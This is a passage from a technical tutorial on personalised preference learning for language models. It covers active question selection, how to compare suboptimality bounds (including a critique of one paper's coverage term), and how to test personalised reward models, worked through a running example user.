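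A badly chosen neighbour is more of a problem. Goran agrees with Ana about everything except humour, and pooling his data with hers gives the same matrix as pooling Farah's. The matrix shows no special gap in humour, so the learner splits its questions between humour and formality. Ana then has 17 answers on humour and Goran has 58, and the fitted humour weight is typically about −0.5, although Ana's true weight is 1. Even 30 questions on humour would only raise the fitted weight to about −0.25.

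ADA-Off-C²PL keeps the same neighbours throughout, so it can't correct this mistake. It would be safer to choose the questions using Ana's own matrix, then use her answers to decide again whose data to pool. Once Ana had answered 32 questions on humour, it would be easy to rule Goran out.

### When pairs cannot isolate the missing feature

The theoretical gain assumes that the learner can find a pair that differs in any chosen direction, but real responses seldom differ in only one way. Suppose every joke also lowers formality by one unit, so that z = (0, −1, 1). After 30 such questions, the smallest eigenvalue is 15 instead of 32, and the standard error on humour is 0.46. The new answers measure humour minus formality, and the learner can separate the two because it already has 38 comparisons on formality. If every available joke were also sarcastic, and no earlier pair had differed in sarcasm,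 no number of answers could separate humour from sarcasm.

The selection rule can choose mixed pairs. For Ana's first question, zᵀM⁻¹z is 0.53 for the pair where the joke also makes the answer less formal and 0.50 for the pair where the joke is the only difference, so the learner picks the mixed pair. A developer can get cleaner pairs by writing the same answer with and without a joke.

*Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) first finds the most informative pair in a continuous space of features. Two further strategies adapt the method to a limited pool by looking for something close to that pair. The method also models how reliable an answer is likely to be, because people give ambiguous answers when two items are nearly identical or have nothing in common. To learn whether someone likes jokes, it is therefore better to compare two versions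 of the same reply, one with a noticeable joke, than to compare a joke with an unrelated serious answer.

The feature map also has to capture humour. If the embedding gives a witty reply and a serious one nearly the same numbers, their difference z is close to zero and the learner will never choose that pair. Asking Ana to compare the two replies anyway would not help, because no weight in the model could represent her answer. The developer can check for this problem by computing z for a few rewritten pairs before asking anybody.

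Long feature vectors cause another difficulty. A typical annotator in the Community Alignment dataset leaves at least 3,895 of 4,096 directions empty, so d\* is at least 3,895. Thirty questions can fill at most 30 of them, so the guaranteed rise is zero. The learner would also use its questions on whichever empty directions the pool offers, whether or not they affect a choice.

It makes more sense to aim at the differences that matter in use. If v is such a difference, asking about z lowers vᵀM⁻¹v by

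(vᵀM⁻¹z)² / (1 + zᵀM⁻¹z)

For Ana's meeting notes, v was (0.8, 0.6, 0). A question about humour does not lower the uncertainty, and one about formality lowers it slightly more than one about detail. For each question, the developer can average this reduction over many pairs from the intended use, then ask the question with the largest average.

### What the experiments measured

Liu and colleagues started ADA-Off-C²PL with 20% of the data and then ran 500 rounds of questions. They compared it with random selection from the same starting point, and with active preference optimisation (APO), which chooses its own questions but has no earlier data. The table shows how much smaller ADA-Off-C²PL's suboptimality gap was.

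| Compared with | Reddit TL;DR | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| APO, no earlier data | 87.6% | 58.7% |
| Random selection, same earlier data | 57.5% | 18.0% |

The comparison with random selection is more useful than the one with APO because it isolates the effect of how questions are chosen. APO also lacked the initial benefit of the fixed data, and its gap was much larger from the beginning.

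The difference between the two datasets fits the theory. In the synthetic data, feature differences are equally likely to point in any direction, so random questions cover them fairly well. Real summaries vary much more in some directions than in others, so targeting the questions can help more. The abstract of *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation* similarly describes the method as most effective when coverage is good for most features and poor for a few.

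These results are weak evidence about how well a budget of 30 questions would work. Each user had 1,000 comparisons, so the initial 20% was about 200, and the 500 questions added two and a half times that many. The Reddit scores also measure agreement with a reward model fitted to the full dataset, as in the tests of Off-C²PL, so they can't show whether targeted questions recovered a taste that the full dataset had barely recorded.

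### Other ways to choose questions

*Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (APO; Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) is the direct predecessor of this approach. APO also picks the most uncertain prompt and pair, but it weights each past comparison by the slope of σ at the current estimate, so comparisons with predictable answers count for less. The learner has to update these weights as answers arrive, so it can't fix the exact list of questions in advance. APO takes a plain average of its estimates, and its gap shrinks as 1/√T after T questions.

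Das and colleagues also prove that choosing prompts at random can fail. In their example, all prompts but one have the same feature difference. With 1,000 prompts and 50 random questions, there is at least a 90% chance that the learner never sees the odd prompt, fits the others perfectly and ranks the two responses to the odd one wrongly, which loses 6.9 units of reward on that prompt. They measure the loss on the worst prompt, and the average loss over all 1,000 prompts is only 0.007. The result matters most when a rare prompt is important, such as a request for advice in an emergency.

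A different approach is to ask about pairs where the user's choice is hard to predict. *Policy Learning via Active Preference Collection with Applications to AI Prompt Routing* (2026) allocates comparisons in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability that one option beats the other. A pair at 50% gets nearly three times as many comparisons as a pair at 90%. This makes sense for ranking a few fixed options, because close pairs need more comparisons to separate. It is a poor way to find a missing preference, since p is also 50% when the learner already knows that the user doesn't care.

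Information gain avoids this confusion. It measures how much an answer y should reduce uncertainty about the preference vector:

H(y) − E[H(y | θ)]

H is entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. If Ana's humour weight is equally likely to be 1 or −1, a question about humour provides 0.16 bits of information. A question about a feature she is known to be indifferent to provides none, although its answer is just as hard to predict. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) applies this idea to robots. The robot starts with tight beliefs about the weights it already knows and flat beliefs about those left unspecified, so the most informative questions automatically concern the unspecified ones.

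Uncertainty is hard to represent in neural reward models because they can have millions of parameters. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) train the network briefly on a small initial dataset and find the few directions in which its parameters moved most. They then track uncertainty only in those directions and sample reward models within them to estimate information gain. On simulated control tasks, this method predicted preferences at least as well as ensembles and other common methods, and ran much faster. If the initial data contain no jokes, though, the chosen directions may leave out humour, in which case the method won't identify comparisons about humour as informative. Zhou and Biyik also describe a version with random directions, which doesn't have this particular bias.

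When preferences are linked, an answer about one can also inform estimates of the others, so fewer questions are needed. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) compares asking about the most uncertain preference with asking the question that reveals most about a hidden profile linking all the preferences. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) chooses its first questions to identify which earlier users a new user resembles. Suppose Ana might belong to Farah's group or Goran's, and her first two answers on humour put the probability of Farah's group at 88%. If she picks the funnier response in four of the next five questions, that probability rises to 99%. Placing her in a known group takes far fewer questions than estimating her humour weight from scratch, but it can't help if she belongs to neither group.

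### When questions have a cost

Liu and colleagues count only the quality of the final policy, so a question costs nothing except its place in the budget. In a live service, the user has to read both answers. CODuel, the method of Puech and colleagues for learning online across users, counts the shortfall of both displayed answers. It chooses the pair with the lowest value of

current regret + h · (expected regret per later question)

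where h is the number of questions left in the session. A slightly worse pair can win if the answer would improve later choices. On the last question h is zero, and CODuel simply shows the two answers it expects to be best.

This lookahead made little difference. It lowered avoidable regret by 0.5% on the development data, which was within the noise. By comparison, removing what CODuel had learned from earlier users raised avoidable regret by 29–31% on new students. CODuel had only six teaching styles to choose from, so ordinary choices were already informative. Deliberate questions should matter more where almost no ordinary pair differs in humour, as in Ana's record.

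CODuel also checks whether borrowing from other users works. After each session, it compares how well two models predicted the user's choices, one trained on earlier users and one trained only on the current user. It uses the first model to choose pairs only while that model has been predicting better than the second. In a simulated population whose users had nothing in common, borrowing without this check raised avoidable regret by 13%, and with the check the increase was within the noise. The same test would suit ADA-Off-C²PL, which cannot detect a neighbour like Goran. Puech and colleagues don't prove a regret bound or a guarantee against harmful borrowing.

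### Sharing a budget among many users

When many users need questions, the developer also has to decide whom to ask. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, study a dataset in which a language model predicts every user's choices and the developer can replace some predictions with real answers. A user's utility U is 1 minus the average squared error of the labels. Their method, WAPA, repeatedly asks the question with the largest gain in total welfare, which is approximately proportional to

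s · w · (U + ε)^(ρ − 1)

Here s is the expected error of the predicted label, w is a priority weight for the user, ε is a small constant, and ρ sets how much extra weight poorly served users get, with none at ρ = 1. At ρ = −5 and ε = 0.5, the settings in the main experiments, the same improvement counts 2.5 times as much for a user at 0.7 as for one at 0.9.

The experiments used simulated people from four world regions and real labels for 20% of comparisons. Average utility rose from about 82% to 90% with WAPA and to 85% with random questions. Much of this gain is automatic, because a real label has no error by definition, so replacing a random 20% of labels removes 20% of the error.

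Training a language model on the labels is a better test. When a chosen tenth of users had double priority and ρ was −5, WAPA achieved 75–86% of the average improvement that real labels for every comparison would have brought. Changing the priorities mattered less than choosing good questions. In the two regions where Ding and colleagues varied the priorities, each measure of the trained model's accuracy for known users changed by at most 0.13 percentage points, while WAPA beat random questions by at least 0.37 points.

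WAPA can miss users whose preferences are rarely observed, because it estimates the error s by asking other language models what the user would choose. Suppose they all give Ana a 10% chance of picking a joke that she would pick 73% of the time. The estimated error is 0.09 but the true error is about 0.59, so WAPA gives little priority to asking her. The score also favours comparisons where the user is indifferent. For these, s is 0.25 even when the model correctly predicts 50%, although the answer reveals nothing about the user's later choices.

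A developer with a limited budget can start by leaving out users for whom the thin direction never affects a choice. It is usually better to spread the questions among the remaining users. Suppose three users each have two comparisons on humour, and their weights could be anywhere between −1 and 1. Asking each user ten questions reduces the total variance of their humour weights by about 0.36, while asking one user all 30 reduces it by about 0.20. More questions should go to users who will often encounter the relevant prompts or for whom a mistake would be serious.

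When a preference is rare, developers can reduce the number of questions by first asking users about it directly. If ten users in 1,000 love jokes and the others are indifferent, giving everybody ten comparisons takes 10,000 answers. Selecting those who pick the joke at least eight times would find about five of the ten, along with 54 people who don't care. Asking people outright whether they want humour takes one question each, and the developer can then use comparisons to check the answers of those who say yes.

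The developer should also decide openly whether any users are owed a minimum standard. Ding and colleagues prove that maximising average utility can leave a group below its minimum even when the budget is large enough to meet every group's, and that suitable group weights can meet all the minimums whenever the budget allows. In their tests with ρ = 1, doubling the weight of a tenth of users gave that group more than a third of the questions and lowered the average both across all users and among the worst-served tenth. Keeping the doubled weight but setting ρ to −5 recovered part of that loss and left the favoured group somewhat worse off.

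## Reading and comparing suboptimality bounds

Most of the methods described so far come with a theorem that bounds the suboptimality gap. The formulas look alike, but comparing their sizes is not a reliable way to rank the methods, because two bounds with the same formula can give different guarantees. Two bounds can also be equivalent even though their formulas differ.

### What to look for

A reader can settle most comparisons by asking six questions of each theorem:

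1. Does the gap count plain reward, or reward minus a KL penalty?
2. Which comparator policy does the learned policy compete with?
3. How does the theorem describe coverage, and whose responses must the data cover?
4. Is the information matrix a sum over comparisons or an average?
5. Does the bound hold with high probability or only on average, and for one user or for all of them together?
6. Which constants and logarithms does the formula leave out?

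The first question matters because a learner with a KL penalty is compared only with the best regularised policy. In the earlier example with τ = 1, that policy shows Ana the response worth 0.4 only 60% of the time and the response worth nothing otherwise. Its regularised gap is zero, but it earns 0.16 less plain reward than always showing her the better response. Notation can also mislead, because *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* (2025) writes the penalty strength as 1/η, so a large η means a weak penalty, whereas a large τ means a strong one.

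The average gap can be small even when users with rare preferences lose a lot of reward. Kang's bound for fixed data limits the expected gap averaged over users. If that average is 0.01 in a population of 1,000, ten people could each lose a full unit of reward while everybody else loses nothing. The gap on a single dataset can also be much larger than the expected gap. An expected gap of 0.01 guarantees only that the gap exceeds 0.1 on at most 10% of datasets.

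### Comparator policies and concentrability

Zhu and colleagues prove their guarantee for every comparator policy π at once. In terms of the summed information matrix M, it has the form

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β √(uᵀM⁻¹u)

where J is expected reward, π̂ is the learned policy, β is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid, and u is the comparator's mean features minus those of the reference response. The square root, with M divided by n, is the concentrability coefficient.

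To get a limit on Ana's full gap, we add the difference in value between her best policy and the comparator. Suppose her best policy adds half a unit of detail and half a unit of humour to a plain response, and is worth 0.90 to her. A policy that adds only the detail is worth 0.40, and the plain response, which is also the reference, is worth 0. An approximate 95% ellipsoid for three weights has β ≈ 5.6. The table gives the resulting limits if Ana makes more comparisons in her usual mix of 60% detail, 38% formality and 2% humour.

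| Ana's comparisons | Comparator: best policy | Comparator: detail only | Comparator: plain response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.02 | 1.22 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.27 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.90 |

All three limits hold at once, so the smallest number in each row is the tightest. With 100 comparisons, the theorem guarantees only that the learner will do no worse than the plain response. With 1,000, the most useful comparator is the policy without jokes, and Ana needs several thousand before the guarantee is useful for humour. A bound stated only for the best policy would have looked uninformative in the first two rows.

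Other theorems require much broader coverage. The coefficient in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, by Park and colleagues, is a worst case over all candidate reward functions. A bound that uses the smallest eigenvalue of M requires coverage in every direction, including those that no sensible policy would use.

### Sums, averages and sample sizes

Zhu and colleagues summarise their result as a gap of order √(d/n), where n is the number of comparisons and d the number of features. Liu and colleagues list the same method with a gap of √(d/λ_min(M)). The two agree because M is n times the average matrix M/n, so

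√(d/λ_min(M)) = √(d/n) · 1/√λ_min(M/n)

For Ana's 100 comparisons, the left side is √(3/2) ≈ 1.22. On the right, the factors are √(3/100) ≈ 0.17 and 1/√0.02 ≈ 7.1, and their product is also 1.22. If she keeps making comparisons in the same proportions, the second factor stays at 7.1 and both sides shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

√(d/n) and √(d/λ_min(M)) no longer shrink at the same rate when the proportion of comparisons that differ in each attribute changes. Suppose Ana makes 9,900 more comparisons and none of them differs in humour. Then √(d/n) falls to 0.017, but the smallest eigenvalue is still 2, so √(d/λ_min(M)) is still 1.22. Readers need the coverage factor to interpret a bound in terms of n, but summaries and abstracts often omit it.

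Active preference optimisation (APO), in which the learner picks every pair itself, has a bound of d/√N after N questions. This is √d times larger than √(d/N) because it already accounts for coverage. If each feature difference has length 1, the eigenvalues of M add up to N, so the smallest is at most N/d. In the best case λ_min(M) equals N/d, and √(d/λ_min(M)) is then d/√N.

The version of Off-C²PL's bound that assumes item regularity comes from the same substitution. Under that assumption, the smallest eigenvalue for N comparisons is at least λN/2, where λ is the slightly reduced regularity constant. Replacing the eigenvalue with this lower limit makes the bound easier to read but not tighter. Under the same assumption, Liu and colleagues show that one well-chosen question replaces at least 1/(d\*λ) recorded comparisons, where d\* is the number of thin directions that share the questions.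 Ana has one thin direction, and 2% of her pairs differ in it, so each question about humour replaces at least 50 recorded comparisons.

### The bounds side by side

In the table, n is the number of comparisons per user, U is the number of users and N is the number of new questions. N_V is the number of pooled comparisons, of which N_W come from mismatched users, and γ̂ is the linking threshold. M̃ is the pooled matrix before the new questions, and M_N is the matrix after them. C⋆ measures coverage of the comparator only, and C measures worst-case coverage. The formulas omit constants and logarithms. All the methods assume Bradley–Terry choices except that of Park and colleagues, which also allows other increasing functions from reward difference to choice probability.

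| Method | Bound on the gap | Main further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic fitting | C⋆ √(d/n) | Linear reward; data cover the comparator |
| Off-C²PL | √d (1 + γ̂√N_W) / √λ_min(M̃) | Linear rewards with bounded weights and features |
| Off-C²PL with item regularity | √(d/λ) (1/√N_V + γ̂√(N_W/N_V)) | As above; pairs vary in every direction; λ is known; linked users have enough data |
| APO | d/√N | Linear reward; learner chooses every pair |
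| ADA-Off-C²PL | √d (1 + γ̂√N_W) / √(λ_min(M_N) + N/d) | As for Off-C²PL; learner chooses N pairs |
| Park and colleagues | C √(k²(d + U)/(Un) + k/n) | k shared reward functions, identifiable up to rotation; diverse users; pairs from one source |
| LoCo-RLHF | √((d_c + d)k/(Un)), with coverage held fixed | d_c known facts about the user determine the reward, through a matrix of rank k |
| Kang | D·exp(−cUn), on average | Shared reward features; best response wins by a fixed margin under every candidate reward |

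Liu and colleagues describe Off-C²PL as needing no coverage assumption, which means its theorem still holds when coverage is poor. But the bound is not useful when a direction has no data, because only the ridge term is left in the smallest eigenvalue and the bound stops improving no matter how many comparisons are added.

If the linking threshold is small enough to exclude mismatched users, N_W is zero and pooling can only add information. Off-C²PL's bound is then at least as good as the eigenvalue form of the single-user bound, apart from a logarithm in U. If the threshold admits mismatched users, its bound is smaller than the single-user bound only if (1 + γ̂√N_W)² is less than the factor by which pooling multiplies the smallest eigenvalue.

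We can also compare ADA-Off-C²PL with APO by removing all the earlier data from ADA-Off-C²PL. Liu and colleagues say that their bound then outperforms APO's because λ_min(M_N) is added to N/d in the denominator. Their feature differences have length at most 2, so N questions raise the smallest eigenvalue by at most 4N/d. Once the ridge term is negligible, the denominator therefore grows by at most a factor of √5. The bound leaves out constants, so it can't establish a constant-factor improvement. The real advantage of ADA-Off-C²PL comes from having earlier data, and mismatched neighbours can cancel it.

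Comparing LoCo-RLHF with Park and colleagues' method is harder. For 1,000 users with 19 comparisons each, 768 features, five shared functions, 20 facts about each user and both coverage factors set to 1, LoCo-RLHF's formula gives 0.46 and Park and colleagues' gives 1.61. Almost all of this difference comes from how much each model lets users vary. Park and colleagues give every user personal mixture weights, which adds error of at least k/n per user, and rather more in their bound. LoCo-RLHF allows only differences that the recorded facts explain, so its smaller bound may apply to a model that cannot represent Ana.

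Kang's row can't be ranked against the others. Its theorem applies only if the margin assumption holds. When it does, the exponential bound eventually becomes smaller than any bound that decays as a power of n, but this can take a very large n when a preference is rare, because c can then be extremely small.

### Upper and lower bounds

Each formula in the table is an upper bound on the suboptimality of a particular algorithm. A minimax lower bound applies to every possible algorithm. For any method, at least one problem in a given class forces a loss of at least a certain size. When the two bounds match up to a constant factor, a better algorithm can't improve the worst case by more than that factor. Larger improvements require better data or a narrower class of problems.

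Zhu and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds for the single-user fit. Among problems whose concentrability coefficient is at most Λ, no method has a worst-case gap below order Λ√(d/n), provided there are more than six features and n is at least of order dΛ². Pessimistic maximum likelihood achieves this rate. The lower bound applies to the worst case in the class, so Ana's own problem may be easier.

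*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, January 2026) gives a lower bound that makes the role of coverage more concrete. The learner sees only pairs of responses drawn from the original language model π₀ and tries to recover the best KL-regularised policy. The hard case has a single prompt and d possible responses. π₀ nearly always writes the same response, while the policy the learner should find uses all d about equally.

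Suppose there are ten responses and π₀ writes each of the nine unusual ones about once in 22,000 attempts. Then only about one pair in 1,200 contains two different responses, and the other comparisons reveal nothing. Kim and colleagues prove that the total error in the estimated weights is at least of order

d √(C/n)

whatever the method. C is their measure of coverage, which compares how much the features vary under the target policy with how much they vary under π₀. In this construction it is about e^R, where R is the permitted size of the reward weights divided by τ. With weights of total size 1 and τ = 0.1, R is 10 and e^R is about 22,000. Halving τ squares this number, to about 485 million.

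The exponential therefore arises because a weak penalty lets the target policy rely heavily on responses that π₀ hardly ever writes, so the learner needs many samples to see them. Kim and colleagues also cite two 2025 results, by Foster and colleagues and by Xie and colleagues, in which even a learner that collects its own data from π₀ first needs an exponentially large sample, because π₀ is otherwise unlikely to write the best response even once.

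An exponential in an upper bound can have a different explanation. Wu and colleagues' guarantee for greedy learning contains exp(2/τ + 1), while results for pessimistic learners in simpler settings avoid such a factor. The pessimistic results don't contradict the lower bound, because they list coverage as a separate term, which would be exponentially large in Kim and colleagues' hard case. A reader who sees a bound "without exponential dependence" should check whether its coverage coefficient is exponentially large.

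The lower bound also depends on where the pairs come from. If a different language model wrote the responses, C measures that model's coverage instead. A developer with a fixed budget for comparisons can therefore avoid the worst case by choosing the pairs well. Kim and colleagues design a sampling scheme that spreads comparisons over the feature space, which the developer can compute before training. The scheme removes the dependence on C when combined with one more round of data.

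### What buys a faster rate

Theorists often invert a bound to give the number of comparisons needed for a gap of ε. If the gap is of order 1/√n, that number is of order 1/ε². The table shows the number required at faster rates, and how many times more data it takes to reduce the gap from 0.1 to 0.01.

| Comparisons needed | Increase | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1/ε² | 100 times | Coverage of the comparator |
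| 1/ε | 10 times | A KL-regularised gap and a fixed penalty strength |
| log(1/ε), fixed data | 2 times | A clear best response on every prompt |
| log(1/ε), new data | 2 times | Fresh comparisons from each updated policy |

The 1/ε rate comes from the shape of the regularised objective. For any policy, the regularised gap equals τ times the policy's KL divergence from the best regularised policy. When the errors in the estimated rewards are small, this is roughly

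(variance of the reward errors across responses) / (2τ)

Reward errors shrink as 1/√n, so their variance shrinks as 1/n, and so does the gap. When performance is measured by plain reward, a small error can make the learner switch completely from one response to another. The possible loss is then proportional to the error and shrinks only as 1/√n. The faster rate is therefore partly due to using a measure that penalises small reward errors less.

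This also explains why the results of Kim and colleagues seem to conflict with those of Wu and colleagues. Kim and colleagues describe offline learning as needing order C/ε² comparisons, where ε is the distance between the estimated and true weights. This is slower than the 1/ε rate of Wu and colleagues. The same theorem of Kim and colleagues also gives a lower bound on the KL divergence of C/n, capped at order 1/d², and the C/n term corresponds to a 1/ε rate.

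Chen and Tan's *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* gives an algorithm for learning linear rewards from fixed data. Its expected loss falls exponentially in n divided by a hardness parameter, so the amount of data needed to reach loss ε grows as log(1/ε). This is compatible with the 1/√n lower bound, which also covers linear rewards, because the lower bound considers the worst problem for each n. Chen and Tan instead fix the problem, which determines the hardness parameter, and let n grow.

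Ana's choice between half a unit of detail and half a unit of humour illustrates both views. With her usual mix of pairs, the standard error of the estimated difference in reward is about 7.2/√n after n comparisons. If the jokes are worth 0.50 and the detail 0.40, a true difference of 0.10, she needs about 14,000 comparisons for a 95% chance that the learner ranks them correctly. Cutting the chance of a mistake from 5% to 0.1% takes 3.5 times as many, because the error probability falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

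The expected loss is the difference in reward times the probability of a wrong ranking. As the difference varies, this loss peaks at about three quarters of a standard error, where it is about 1.2/√n. The most harmful difference is 0.54 with 100 comparisons and 0.054 with 10,000. However much data the learner has, some differences are small enough that it would still often get the ranking wrong. Someone planning for one known problem can hope for the exponential rate, but a service with many users and prompts will keep encountering near-ties.

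The fast rate for new data has a separate cause in Kim and colleagues' analysis. Each round of training moves the language model towards the target policy, which makes the next round's pairs more informative. If the batches are large enough, the error shrinks by a constant factor each round. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot improve its data in this way.

### Checking Off-C²PL's coverage term

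The main bound for Off-C²PL in the October 2025 preprint shows why the comparator matters. The bound multiplies the noise and bias terms by a coverage coefficient. The formula calculates this coefficient from the features of the learned policy, but in the discussion below it and the last line of the proof, the coefficient concerns the optimal policy.

The printed formula can't be right. Suppose the learner is so cautious that it always returns the plain response, and the developer uses that response as the reference. The learned policy's features then equal the reference features, so the coefficient is zero and the formula gives a gap of zero. But Ana would gain 0.40 from added detail alone. With the optimal policy in the formula, the coefficient is positive, which removes the contradiction.

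The theorem's guarantee depends on whether its bound uses coverage of the optimal policy or of the learned policy. Coverage of the optimal policy is a condition on the data. If Ana's comparisons cover responses she would love, a pessimistic learner will find something nearly as good. We can't calculate this coverage exactly because it depends on her unknown weights. Coverage of the learned policy is easy to calculate after training, but it shows only how uncertain the learner is about the responses it chose, so it can be perfect even when the policy ignores most of what Ana wants.

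The proof itself supports a slightly weaker statement than its last line. Write c(π) for the coverage coefficient of policy π using the pooled matrix, β for the penalty weight and b = (γ̂/2)√(dN_W) for the bias from mismatched users. The steps in the appendix give

gap ≤ (2β + b) · c(π⋆) + b · c(π̂)

The final line replaces c(π̂) with c(π⋆) without justification. The second term arises because the algorithm's penalty accounts for noise but not for bias, so the learner can overrate responses that its neighbours like. If there are no mismatched users, b is zero and the guarantee depends only on the optimal policy, as intended. The coarser bound in the table also still holds, because the smallest eigenvalue limits c(π) for every policy.

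A developer could fix the general case by adding b to the penalty weight. N_W is unknown, but it is at most the number of borrowed comparisons. Adding b removes the overestimation term and makes the gap at most 2(β + b) · c(π⋆), but it also makes the learner more cautious.

The abstract of the ICML 2026 version, *Offline Preference Learning with Clustering and Active Data-Augmentation*, refers to coverage of the features that the optimal policy induces. This agrees with the preprint's discussion and, when there are no mismatched users, with its proof. But the abstract doesn't state the theorem, so anyone relying on the exact bound should check the final version's formula and this last step.

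### How large the constants are

Zhu and colleagues leave a constant C unspecified, so nobody can use their theorem to calculate a sample size. Liu and colleagues give every constant, which makes their penalty easy to test. For a response that differs from the reference by one unit along one feature, the penalty is

β / √(m + λ/κ), with β = [2√(d log(1 + 4κN/(λd)) + 2 log(2U/δ)) + √(λκ)] / κ

Here m is the number of comparisons on each feature, N = dm is the total, λ is now the ridge parameter, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and κ ≈ 0.105. Preference vectors have length at most 1, so a one-unit shift benefits anyone by at most 1, and a penalty of 1 cancels even the largest benefit.

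With three features, one user, λ = 1 and δ = 0.05, the penalty falls below 1 only when m, the number of comparisons per feature, reaches about 12,700, or about 38,000 comparisons in total. With 1,000 users, m must reach about 18,000. The theorem also requires δ to shrink as the data grow. For one user with this much data, δ would have to be about 0.00014, which raises the required m from about 12,700 to roughly 17,400.

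After 12,700 near-indifferent choices, the theorem's penalty is only just smaller than the largest possible benefit. The standard error of a weight is by then 0.018, so an ordinary 95% confidence interval would put the weight within about 0.04 of its estimate. For Ana's 100 comparisons, the formula gives a penalty of 4.7 on half a unit of detail and 11.5 on half a unit of humour, so a learner that applied it literally would return the plain response to every prompt.

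Part of the excess is easy to remove. The proof treats the randomness in each choice as sub-Gaussian with parameter 2, meaning its tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation 2. A choice can only be 0 or 1, so a standard inequality by Hoeffding gives a parameter of 1/2. Using 1/2 lowers the requirement from 12,700 comparisons per feature to about 700.

The other large factor is the curvature constant κ, the smallest slope of σ over the permitted reward differences. At the largest permitted difference, 2, the user picks the better response 88% of the time and the slope is 0.105. The bound therefore contains a factor of 1/κ ≈ 9.5, which grows exponentially with the range of rewards. It is about 57 if preference vectors may have length 2, and about 405 if they may have length 3.

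Even published values of this constant need checking. In their theorem for pairwise comparisons, Zhu and colleagues take the lowest slope to be the slope at a reward difference of LB, where L limits the length of the features and B that of the weights. But the rewards of two responses can differ by as much as 2LB, and their theorem for rankings split into pairs uses that value. With L = B = 1, the constant is 0.197 in the first theorem and 0.105 in the second, although the two theorems describe the same problem when each ranking has two items.

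The factor 1/κ arises because the proof combines two worst cases that can't occur together. It assumes that every comparison has the lowest slope, and so carries the least information, and that every choice is as random as a coin toss. In the Bradley–Terry model, the variance of a choice equals the slope, so a less informative choice is also less noisy. When Ana picks one response 88% of the time, for example, the variance is 0.105 instead of 0.25. A proof that accounts for this can replace 1/κ with 1/√κ.

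Liu and colleagues note that earlier work on single users achieves this with mirror descent, an optimisation technique, and that theorists consider the improved dependence tight. They leave the extension to clusters of users as an open problem. Putting 1/√κ into the penalty formula and keeping the other constants would lower the requirement from 12,700 comparisons per feature to about 1,000. For preference vectors of length 3, the factor would fall from 405 to 20. An actual proof might introduce other constants, so these figures are only a rough indication of the possible gain.

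### Using the bounds

Ratios of bounds are more reliable than absolute values because many of the constants cancel, but they still depend on details such as the ridge term. Without that term, thirty questions about humour raise Ana's smallest eigenvalue from 2 to 32 and divide the eigenvalue bound by 4. The ridge term in the theorem adds 9.5 to both eigenvalues, so the bound falls by a factor of only 1.9, although her humour estimate improves by the same amount.

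Standard errors are a better guide than the bounds to how many comparisons to collect. So is a simulation in which artificial users with known weights judge the pairs in the actual dataset. The bounds are more useful for deciding what kind of help a project needs. If the coverage coefficient is infinite, more data from the same source will never make it finite. If an upper bound already matches the lower bound for its class, working on better pairs will help more than working on a new algorithm. When one method has a much faster guaranteed rate than another, the reader should look for the assumption that makes the faster rate possible and ask whether it would hold for somebody like Ana.

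## Testing a personalised reward model before relying on it

The suboptimality gap compares a policy with the best possible one for Ana, so computing it requires her true preference vector. Developers don't know that vector for a real user, so they have to measure something else, such as how often the model correctly predicts Ana's choices, and each substitute can miss serious failures.

### What stands in for the suboptimality gap

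The most common substitute is held-out accuracy, the share of comparisons kept out of training in which the model gives the chosen response the higher reward. Even a perfect model scores well below 100%, because people choose partly at random. Suppose Ana's true weights on detail, formality and humour are 0.8, 0.6 and 1. With her usual mix of pairs, a model with exactly these weights would predict 67% of her choices correctly.

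When each pair differs in a single feature, accuracy also depends only on the signs of the weights. The fit to Ana's 100 choices gave weights of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.9. All three signs are right, so this fit has the same expected accuracy as the perfect model. But it can still choose the wrong response when several features differ. If one response has an extra unit of both detail and formality and the other has an extra unit of humour, the fitted model scores the funnier one higher, by 0.9 to 0.5. The funnier response's true value is 1.0 and the other's is 1.4, so Ana loses 0.4.

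Another option is to fit a reference reward model to all the data and treat the policy it implies as optimal, as Liu and colleagues did for Reddit TL;DR. The same choices then help to train and evaluate the policy. If Ana dislikes humour, with a weight of −1, there is still a 7% chance that she picked the funnier response in both of her comparisons involving humour. If she did, the reference model would score half a unit of humour above half a unit of detail. A policy that chose the humour would have a measured gap of zero and a true gap of 0.90.

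Researchers who simulate users choose the preference vectors, so they can compute the gap exactly. The result applies to real people only if they resemble the simulated users. Dong and colleagues point out that simulated users never contradict themselves, but doubt that human consistency exceeds 0.9. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, note that the simulated PRISM labels used for PReF's results suit methods that need overlapping judgements, which real PRISM participants hardly ever provided.

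The test closest to the real goal is to collect new judgements by showing people responses from the personalised and shared systems, without saying which is which, and asking which they prefer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer in each pair drew on stored memories about the person and the other did not. Under ordinary instructions, participants preferred the answer with memories 38.7% of the time and the one without 41.9%. When the instructions encouraged the language model to use personal context whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%. The researchers had selected pairs with large differences, so these rates may not hold for everyday use.

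Fresh judgements are expensive and noisy. When participants had first expressed a strong preference, they favoured the same response three days later in 73.9% of cases. The paper compares its model's accuracy of 72.8% with this figure, but the best achievable accuracy may be higher. Agreement between two judgements is reduced by randomness in both, while a model that always predicts a person's usual choice is affected only by randomness in the judgement it is tested on. Agreement of 73.9% is therefore compatible with a maximum accuracy anywhere from 74% to 85%.

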